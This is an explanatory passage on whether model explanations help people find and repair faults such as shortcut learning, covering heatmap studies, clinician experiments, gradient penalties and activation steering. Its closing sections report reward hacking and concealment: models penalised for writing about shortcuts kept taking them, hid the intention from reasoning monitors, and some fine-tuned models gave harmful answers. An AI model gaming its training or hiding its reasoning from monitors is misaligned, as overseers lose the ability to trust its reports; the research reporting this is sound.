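Engineers trust explanations in large part because of a few well-known discoveries of shortcuts, which are ways for a model to score well without doing what its makers intended. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described one in 2019. An image classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. Heatmaps of the most influential pixels kept highlighting the bottom left corner of horse pictures, where about a fifth of the pictures had a photographer's tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse.

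Ordinary testing had missed this. Engineers usually measure accuracy on data held back from training, but the held-back horse pictures had the same tags. The heatmaps led the researchers to suspect the tags, and they confirmed this by editing the pictures.

In the 1990s, researchers on an American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, made of readable rules and trained on the same records, contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The doctors on the project knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and that treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients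 home, they would have lost the care that kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use the network on patients. More testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem, since patients with asthma had died less often in those records. People could find the problem by reading the rule, but only if they knew enough medicine to see that the rule was absurd.

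In one study of chest X-rays, testing revealed a fault and heatmaps then suggested its cause. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospital systems. On new X-rays from the same systems, it gave a patient with pneumonia a higher score than a patient without it about 93 per cent of the time. At a third institution, the figure fell to about 82 per cent. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the X-rays from one of the original systems and about 1 per cent from the other, so a network could do well just by recognising where an X-ray came from. The heatmaps suggested that this network was doing so, because they highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place metal markers that differ between hospitals.

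All three stories are successes that researchers chose to publish. Nobody records the cases in which an engineer looked at a heatmap of a faulty model and saw nothing unusual.

### Planting faults to see who finds them

To measure how often explanations work, researchers build a known fault into a model and see whether readers find it. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 when they introduced LIME. They trained a model to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which all the wolves stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, ten trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test was easy because snow is hard to miss and the two wrong predictions among the ten, on a wolf without snow and a husky with it, already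 suggested that the model relied on snow.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of fault. They trained one model on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model then correctly classified 97 per cent of pictures that showed only a background. Heatmaps highlighted the background, but they didn't help with another fault, wrong labels on 10 per cent of the training pictures. The heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much the same whether the model had learned from the right label or the wrong one.

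The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells software for recognising dog breeds. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. Participants firmly rejected the last model because its answers were visibly wrong, and paid little attention to the heatmaps. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. Engineers need explanations most for faults like this one, where the outputs look right.

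#### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a fault that the reader has no reason to suspect. One of their models estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. In the training data, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated

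spurious score = share of other X-rays that the model moves into the pre-puberty group when someone adds the signal

They counted a model as faulty if this share was above 85 per cent, and as sound if it was below 10 per cent for every signal and every age group.

An engineer who already suspects the tag can put it on an X-ray and check whether the heatmap highlights it. The heatmaps usually did. Their average similarity to an ideal heatmap, which would highlight only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without it, and the heatmaps for those X-rays showed no sign of the fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

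The heatmaps also gave false alarms. When the researchers put the tag on X-rays and ran them through a model without the fault, the heatmaps still resembled the ideal heatmap for a faulty model, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defines, was less prone to false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but an engineer can test only for concepts she has thought of.

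The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a model for use. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of these people about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
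| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores from TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images that most influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the concept scores were effective, and only with a warning. This is fair if the aim is to keep a faulty model out of use, since a rating of 3 is neutral. But even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. Doubt about a model may be reason enough for an engineer to run another test.

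*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that explanations often contain a good deal of information about an unknown shortcut, but in forms that people cannot see. If so, software might find what human readers miss. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from planted faults might not hold for real ones. Real investigations may be easier in one respect, because they often begin with a visible error, as when Claude answered English questions in Russian, so the engineer knows where to look.

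### Whether users notice a wrong output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. They all saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which worked well for most flats but gave far too high a price for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

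In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the model's mistaken price for the three-bathroom flat less than people who saw only the prediction. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who read a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suggest that the figures in the formula distracted people from the flat itself.

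The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have done better. But the researchers had found the model's weakness by reading in its formula how much it added for a bathroom, and they chose flats that would expose the problem. The formula that hindered participants judging a single price had therefore helped the researchers find a fault.

#### Clinicians with a biased model

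Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They had help from a reasonably accurate model in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that rated pneumonia highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

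Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the models added or took away.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. In an example from Michigan Engineering, the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs of a patient who did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to realise that bone density is a sign of age, and then that the model was using age to predict pneumonia.

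The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so a useful effect cannot be ruled out. But even recovering 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than with no AI.

#### Later evidence

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment was one of only eight studies, about 16 per cent of those in the review, rated as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 people understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two other kinds. The participants were not medical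 experts, and their trust in an explanation does not show that they could use it to find an error.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people making decisions with AI. About half of the results came from people who saw explanations, and the explanations made no significant difference to the quality of decisions. An average over so many tasks can hide cases in which explanations help. Still, a company that relies on explanations to help its staff catch a model's errors should test whether they do in its own work.

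### Checking written reasoning and correcting explanations

The layout of an explanation can also affect what people notice. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 university students checked a language model's step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. Each student judged ten solutions in one format and had to identify the wrong step if there was one. The interactive formats let students step through the solution and follow colour-coded numbers. The effect size r compares each interactive format with plain text on the share of solutions that students judged correctly. A value of 1 would mean that every student with the interactive format did better than every student with plain text, and 0 would mean no overall difference.

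| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 0.32 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 0.38 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 0.51 |

Students using the diagram took 58 seconds per solution on average, against 65 for plain text, but this difference was not significant.

Nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90 per cent, more than any group achieved. The figures for finding the wrong step are better evidence because students could not reach them by rejecting everything. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, which would take up much of a reviewer's time when most decisions are right. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall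 test statistic for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time, which is probably a copying mistake, but they give separate figures for the comparisons between individual formats.

The researchers had put the errors in the text, so a careful reader could find all of them. A better layout would not reveal an influence that is missing from the written reasoning.

In some systems, people correct a model's explanations, and developers use the corrections to retrain the model. An earlier study had found that people who first saw an AI do well later relied on it too much, which could make their corrections worse. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 359 and 354 people. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box marked the area that had supposedly led a model to detect a face. They had six seconds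 to confirm the box or move it. The model was fictitious, so the researchers could control whether the boxes' accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

The order made little difference. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered an average of 76, 75 and 76 per cent of the face in the three groups. The effect was clearest in difficult pictures with a misplaced box, where the final boxes of participants who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups. In the second experiment, participants believed that the developers had updated the model between two sessions, and all three groups then averaged 78 per cent.

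The quality of the corrections may be a bigger concern. When the model's box was wrong, participants' boxes covered only 69 per cent of the face in both experiments. The time limit and the blurring account for some of the shortfall.

### Valuing an explanation by what the reader does

These experiments measure ratings, diagnoses and detected errors, which are hard to compare. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a common measure, which is how much an explanation improves the reader's action. A researcher first lists the possible states of the world s, the actions a that the reader can take, and a score u(a, s) for each action in each state. The best average score that anyone could reach with information V is

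R(V) = average over v of [max over a of the expected u(a, s) given v]

where v is what the reader learns in a particular case. The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the best average score without any information about the case.

In debugging, the engineer's action is to choose a repaired model, and the score is that model's accuracy on new cases. In an audit, the action is to name the bias in the training data, and the score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

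Suppose a lender knows that it wrongly refuses some applicants with late payments. In its experience, the cause of such problems is mistaken payment records in 50 per cent of cases, too heavy a penalty for late payments in 30 per cent, and a rule about postcodes in 20 per cent. An engineer has time for one repair and scores 1 if she chooses the right one.

| Information | Best average score | Value |
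|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution that names late payment whatever the cause | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual that reveals the postcode rule whenever it is the cause | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Full investigation | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With no information, she corrects the records and is right half the time. The attribution does not help her here, even if it is entirely faithful, because it never changes her choice. With the counterfactual, she changes the postcode rule when it is at fault and corrects the records otherwise, and she is right 70 per cent of the time.

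Real readers may do worse. If the engineer acts on the counterfactual only half the time, her score is 0.6 and her actual gain is 0.1. Guo and colleagues call this gain the behavioural value and measure it by comparing people who have the explanation with people who don't. Here, training the engineer could double the gain without any change to the explanation software.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reader who already has the inputs and the output gains nothing from an explanation, because the software computes the explanation from them. Explanations can help people only because people cannot, or do not, extract all the information in the inputs and output.

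Their reanalysis of an older experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews shows why a suitable comparison matters. Heatmaps of the words that had influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. When people judged whether the writers of product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points across two sets of reviews.

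To calculate the measure, researchers need to know how often each explanation occurs with each fault. Nobody has those figures for a fault that hasn't been seen yet. Researchers can get them by planting faults in experiments, but only for the kinds of fault they think to plant.

### Attention when reading becomes routine

Participants in most of these experiments judged a few dozen cases or fewer, many of which contained errors. Someone who reads explanations as a routine job would do it for months, and nearly all the explanations would describe correct decisions.

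Research on other inspection work suggests that such a reader would miss more faults. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

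In the earlier example of a lender's fault, where 1 per cent of decisions were wrong, a similar loss of attention would reduce a reader's chance of recognising the fault from the explanation of a wrong decision from 50 to about 38 per cent. Someone who read every explanation would then find the fault after 2.7 errors on average instead of two. Finding it took 100 errors when explanations were given only on demand, so routine reading would lose its advantage only if the reader recognised the fault in one wrong decision in a hundred.

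That could happen if people stopped reading the explanations and just clicked "approve". Hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions is a discouraging precedent. Studies have found that doctors override anywhere from about half to nearly all of the warnings, often with good reason, because so many are irrelevant.

Organisations can help reviewers catch more faults. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A lender could similarly mix explanations of planted faults in with the real ones. Based on the experiments with flats, it may also help to ask reviewers for their own decision before they see the model's, and to point out unusual cases. Reviewers can also look at explanations in groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that sorted heatmaps by similarity, which grouped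 the horse pictures that had the tag.

#### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could read every explanation without tiring, and could rerun a case to check a suspicion before reporting it to a person. The audit experiment by Guo and colleagues gives some idea of how well such a reviewer uses explanations, because a language model took the place of human readers. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, then asked the language model Qwen3-14B to judge from a model's internal features whether its training had included the toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they improved Qwen's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Five features improved it by 4 points, still far below what was possible.

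Qwen3-14B is a small model, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. But the agent that investigated the altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 also failed about six times in seven, even with descriptions of the model's activations.

An imperfect AI reviewer could still save people a lot of reading. Suppose it flags half of the explanations of wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the others. Of the lender's 10,000 decisions, 100 are wrong, so the reviewer would flag 50 of those and 495 correct ones. A person could read these 545 explanations in about 91 hours, instead of nearly 1,700 hours for all of them. About one in eleven of the flagged decisions would be wrong, compared with one in a hundred overall, which should also help the person stay alert.

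The calculation assumes that the AI reviewer misses errors at random. If the reviewer comes from the same developer as the model it checks, or was trained on similar data, it may accept the same bad reasons and miss every error that a particular fault produces. The lender would therefore also need people to read a random sample of the explanations the AI reviewer did not flag.

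## How a fault is repaired once it has been found

Once a reviewer has traced a flagged decision to a fault, the lender has to choose a repair. It can reverse the decision, add a rule outside the model, retrain the model on changed data, or alter the model directly. Deeper repairs can protect more people, but they require more detailed explanations and are more likely to change correct decisions.

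### Overturning decisions and adding rules

A reviewer who can tell that a decision was wrong can overturn it without knowing how the model reached it. The explanation becomes useful afterwards, because the lender can search its records for other refusals with the same explanation and reconsider those too, though this does not change the model.

A rule can catch the error before it affects anyone else. To write one, engineers need an explanation that identifies when the model goes wrong, in terms the software can check. The hospitals in the pneumonia project could have used the neural network with a rule that a doctor must assess every patient with asthma, whatever the network predicted. Engineers can write such a rule quickly, test it separately and remove it later.

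But a rule covers only the conditions somebody has noticed, so a rule about asthma would not have corrected a similar error about chest pain. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers on that project, found that error later when he trained a readable model on pneumonia records. In that model, a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, presumably because those patients got help sooner too.

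### Repairing the data

To repair the data, an engineer needs an explanation that traces the error to the training examples that caused it. The researchers who investigated Claude's Russian answers had to guess what such examples would look like. Influence functions make the search more direct by estimating how a model's prediction would change if its developers had left out a given training example. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) reports that researchers used influence functions in 2017 to find wrongly labelled examples, and in 2025 to find the demonstrations that made a robot worse at its task. Without those demonstrations, the robot matched or beat the best earlier results with 33 per cent of the original training data.

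A dataset can be at fault even when every example in it is correct. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets, these models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, so they had learned something other than how the sentences relate. Some researchers responded by filtering out the examples that gave away the answer, and others by collecting harder ones.

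Better data must include cases in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. The pneumonia records contained few asthma patients who had gone without intensive care, so relabelling the records could not show how many asthma patients would die without it. Retraining can also change decisions unrelated to the fault. After a lender corrects its payment records and retrains its model, the new model may refuse some applicants whom the old one rightly approved.

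### When another input replaces the one removed

The simplest change to the data is to delete the input that the model should not use, but related inputs can take its place.

Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points of risk for living in a flagged postcode. Half of all applicants live in one, and 80 per cent of them own an old phone, compared with 20 per cent of other applicants. The lender removes postcode from the model's inputs and retrains it on the same outcomes. Since 80 per cent of people with old phones live in flagged postcodes, and only 20 per cent of people with new phones do, the best-fitting model now adds 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points for an old phone. The average gap in risk scores between flagged and other postcodes falls from 10 points to 6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.6.

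The deletion closes about two-thirds of the gap, roughly as much as removing sex did in the heart attack model. It also creates a new error. One in five applicants from other postcodes now gets 6 extra points for owning an old phone, which previously added none. With more stand-ins, such as shopping habits or the time of the application, the model could reproduce more of the original gap.

In 2011 the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor instead proposed keeping the unwanted input during training and neutralising it afterwards. In this example, the model would assign all 10 points to the postcode and none to the phone. The lender would then enter the same postcode value for every applicant, which removes the gap completely. To do this for gender or ethnicity, the lender has to collect data that it may not be allowed to hold. A neural network also separates the effects of the two inputs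 less cleanly.

Language models have a similar problem. According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), one group of researchers found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) shows that general-purpose penalties on a model's weights can strengthen a shortcut. One common penalty, L1, adds up the sizes of all the weights. Suppose three unrelated symptoms should each have a weight of 1, and a hospital's tag happens to track their sum. If all the inputs are on the same scale, the penalty is 3 when the model relies on the symptoms and about 1.7 when it relies on the tag, so L1 pushes the model towards the tag. According to the paper, such penalties can also suppress inputs that do cause the outcome.

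### Training a model to be right for the right reasons

A more targeted penalty applies only where a person has marked an input as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced this method. In the simplified form given by Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, training minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖² + β ‖θ‖²

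The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where f(x) is the model's output for case x and y is the right answer. In the second term, ∇f(x) lists how steeply the output changes when each input changes slightly, and m is a mask with a 1 for each irrelevant input and a 0 for every other input. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, so only the slopes for irrelevant inputs are penalized. The third term penalizes large parameters θ, and λ and β set the strength of the two added penalties.

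For example, if an X-ray model's output has a slope of 0.5 for the hospital tag and 0.3 for a shadow on the lung, and a radiologist has marked only the tag, the second term is λ × 0.25. Halving the tag's slope would cut this term to a quarter of its value. The shadow adds nothing to it because the radiologist didn't mark it. The explanation therefore has to show, for each case, which part of the input the model should ignore. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty instead of deleting the marked inputs because people's marks can be imprecise.

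Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. They added a grey square to a random corner of each training picture, with a shade that depended on the digit. In the test pictures, the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training pictures right but only 55 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 96 per cent on test pictures without squares. They report that the penalty overcame the problem.

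Another of their experiments shows that the penalty can discourage a model from using one rule without specifying which rule it should use instead. They generated tiny pictures that could be sorted correctly using either the corner pixels or three pixels in the top row. Without the penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 pictures, or 5 per cent of the data, it learned the top-row rule instead. When every training batch included some marked pictures, 50 were enough.

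The penalty thus determines which inputs the model should avoid but not which it should use instead. If a radiologist marks the hospital tag, the network might switch to the lung or to some other trace of the hospital. An engineer therefore has to compute new explanations after the repair. Ross and colleagues also use this switching to produce alternative models. They train a model, mark the inputs it relied on most, train another that avoids them, and repeat until accuracy falls. An expert can then choose the model that relies on the most sensible inputs.

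#### Flat slopes and a stronger penalty

A slope describes only how the output responds to a small change in an input. Suppose a model's output rises steeply as a hospital tag passes half its full brightness and stays flat at every other brightness. On an X-ray with a fully bright tag, dimming the tag slightly doesn't change the output, so the slope and the penalty are both zero. Yet erasing the tag would reverse the diagnosis. The explanation would look corrected even though the model still depended on the tag.

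Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the steepest slope in the surrounding area:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max over ξ of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here ξ is any change to the marked inputs up to a chosen size. If that size is large enough to dim the tag below half brightness, the penalty detects the dependence. An exact search is impractical for complex networks, so the researchers approximate it, for example by trying random changes. Across several datasets, their method made 20 per cent fewer errors on test cases than the best earlier methods, and it worked with marks on only a fifth of the training examples. The largest networks they tested are small compared with today's language models.

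#### The correction loop

People can supply the marks in repeated rounds, a procedure called explanatory interactive learning. Pesenti and colleagues describe two alternating stages, which come to four steps in practice:

1. The software selects some cases and shows a person the model's output and explanation for each.
2. The person accepts the explanation or corrects it, for example by marking part of a scan that the model should not use.
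3. The developers train the model again with these corrections, for instance by turning the marks into the mask m.
4. The software selects new cases, and the person checks whether the explanations have improved.

Lay people have adapted spam filters to their own email by correcting the filters' explanations, and scientists have used the same method to stop models from relying on misleading features of their data. The method suits models that give the right answer for the wrong reason, because feedback on the answer alone would not fix the reasoning.

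Ghitu and colleagues found that the quality of the marks mattered more than their number. This is a concern for routine use because people's corrections in the experiments with blurred faces were often imprecise. A lender might do better to have an expert mark a few hundred cases carefully than to collect thousands of hurried corrections.

### Editing a concept or a fact

Some models let a person correct a concept instead of a set of pixels. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that experts have named, such as the presence of bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then bases its output on those estimates. If the model overlooks the bone spurs, a doctor can correct that estimate and the model recalculates the result. Lee and colleagues report that such corrections significantly improved a model's assessments of arthritis of the knee. They note that experts have to define the concepts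 in advance and that the concepts seldom transfer to other tasks.

Correcting a concept for one patient does not change the model. In a readable model, an engineer can change the rule, for example by deleting the term that lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma. The repair is exact, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide what should replace the term, because the records contain no reliable figure.

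A language model has no separate term for each fact, so an engineer first has to find where to make the change. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues scrambled a model's activations for a name, such as "Space Needle", then restored them one place at a time to see which restorations brought back the correct answer, "Seattle". They then edited the weights in that part of the network so that the model gave a new answer. It seemed that finding a fact shows where to edit it.

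Peter Hase and colleagues tested this conclusion in 2023 and found that it did not hold. The success of an edit depended heavily on which layer they changed, but knowing where the tracing method had located a fact hardly helped them predict the best layer. They could often change a fact by editing a layer far from that location. So an explanation can correctly identify a place where information matters and still be a poor guide to repair. An edit may also fail to update related facts. For example, a model that has learned a company's new address might still give the old time zone.

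### A test of steering on medical messages

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. The explanation must supply a direction, a pattern of changes to the activations that produces the desired behaviour. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering and related methods could correct dangerous errors.

The study used 400 short texts about patients. A doctor wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these described a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of these described a hazard. Two small language models had to assess whether each text required action. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 per cent. Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with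 33,732 medical concepts, detected 51, or 35 per cent.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical model that takes another model's activations as input, to separate hazards from harmless texts. On Qwen's activations it reached an AUROC of 98.2 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Basu and colleagues concluded that Qwen's activations contained nearly all the information the model needed, but that it failed to act on it.

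They tried four ways to close the gap:

- **Concepts.** For each case, they changed the values of the 20 Steerling concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard.
- **Features.** They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features of which only a few should be active at once. They then raised the 20 features most closely associated with hazards.
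- **Patching.** They subtracted Qwen's average activations on missed hazards from its average on detected hazards, and added this difference at layer 22 of the network while the model ran.
- **Steering.** They did almost the same at layer 23, where the probe had worked best.

The last two methods replace the original activation h with h + αv, where v is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength.

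| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | Steerling | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts switched off | Steerling | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Hazard features raised | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Steering, strength 1 | Qwen | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
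| Random direction, strength 1 | Qwen | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Steering, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

The results for Steerling cover only the texts written by the doctor. The model performed best with its hazard concepts switched off, which makes little sense if they represent an awareness of danger, and switching off random concepts had a statistically indistinguishable effect. Nearly all of Steerling's concepts were almost inactive on every text, so the model probably relied mostly on other computations.

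Strong steering did better, raising the number of hazards that Qwen detected from 65 to 80 of 144, or 56 per cent. It still left three-quarters of the misses uncorrected, and the figure may be optimistic because the researchers computed the direction from the same cases on which they tested it. They did not test a random direction at strength 10, though at strength 5 a random direction did more harm than good while steering helped. The comparison also counts only hazards, and steering may have added false alarms among the 256 harmless texts if it made Qwen raise the alarm more often in general.

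#### How much the study proves

The gap between what Qwen's activations contained and what it wrote is probably smaller than it looks. The software counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so it missed answers that told staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a broader list of phrases, Qwen detected 73 per cent of the hazards. An AUROC also can't be compared directly with a detection rate, because the detection rate depends on how readily the model flags a hazard.

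The probe may have relied on a shortcut. The doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous texts, while 188 of the 256 harmless texts were real messages. A probe that detected only whether a text was real or invented would reach an AUROC of about 83 per cent. The actual probe scored 96 per cent even at the first layer, where Qwen has done little processing, so much of its success may come from the wording of the texts rather than from Qwen's assessment of the patient.

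The failure of the features is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 activations, which is very few for this purpose, and it had an average of 1,455 features active at once, which is too many to be considered sparse. Changing random features also had no effect. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the changes, but the changes may have been too weak or may not have reached the model properly.

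The study tested only two small models on one task, so it cannot show that steering fails in general, but it is still a useful warning against assuming that a fault is fixed once it can be detected. Basu and colleagues suggest training methods that change the weights, or using the probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. The alarm would avoid the need to repair the model, but the probe would have to work on real messages, and this dataset contained only 12 real hazards.

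### Repairs that worked better

Some of the clearest successes of 2025 used activations to guide training. Helena Casademunt and colleagues studied models that learned to write insecure code and also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They found directions in the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts and removed them during training, so the models had to learn the coding task without those directions. Harmful answers became about ten times rarer, and the models did no worse on the coding task.

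OpenAI researchers investigated the same kind of fault that year and found a feature in the model's activations that was associated with a "toxic" character. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. The feature helped explain and detect the fault, but the repair was ordinary training that an engineer could have tried without it.

Ordinary methods often do better in direct comparisons too. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which rewriting the prompt or training the model further often changed its behaviour more effectively than steering its internal activations. Steering has sometimes worked, as when a tool called Sieve changed how a model used search patterns in code. But an engineer has little reason to start with the activations when a clear instruction can fix the fault.

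These successes and the medical study do not conflict. Casademunt and colleagues were able to stop a model from forming a broad habit during training. Basu and colleagues tried to correct many different oversights, from overdoses to allergic reactions, with one direction in a model that had already been trained.

### Correcting the explanation instead of the system

Training a model on its explanations can improve the explanations without improving the behaviour. Google ran into this problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training rewards both.

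Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26 per cent increase, the number it mentioned would fall from 89 to 80 and the number it left out would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see a modest improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would see a large one, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

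In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, but OpenAI researchers reported a similar result in 2025. They deliberately penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, and it learned to hide the intention and often still cheated. Google cites its own case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

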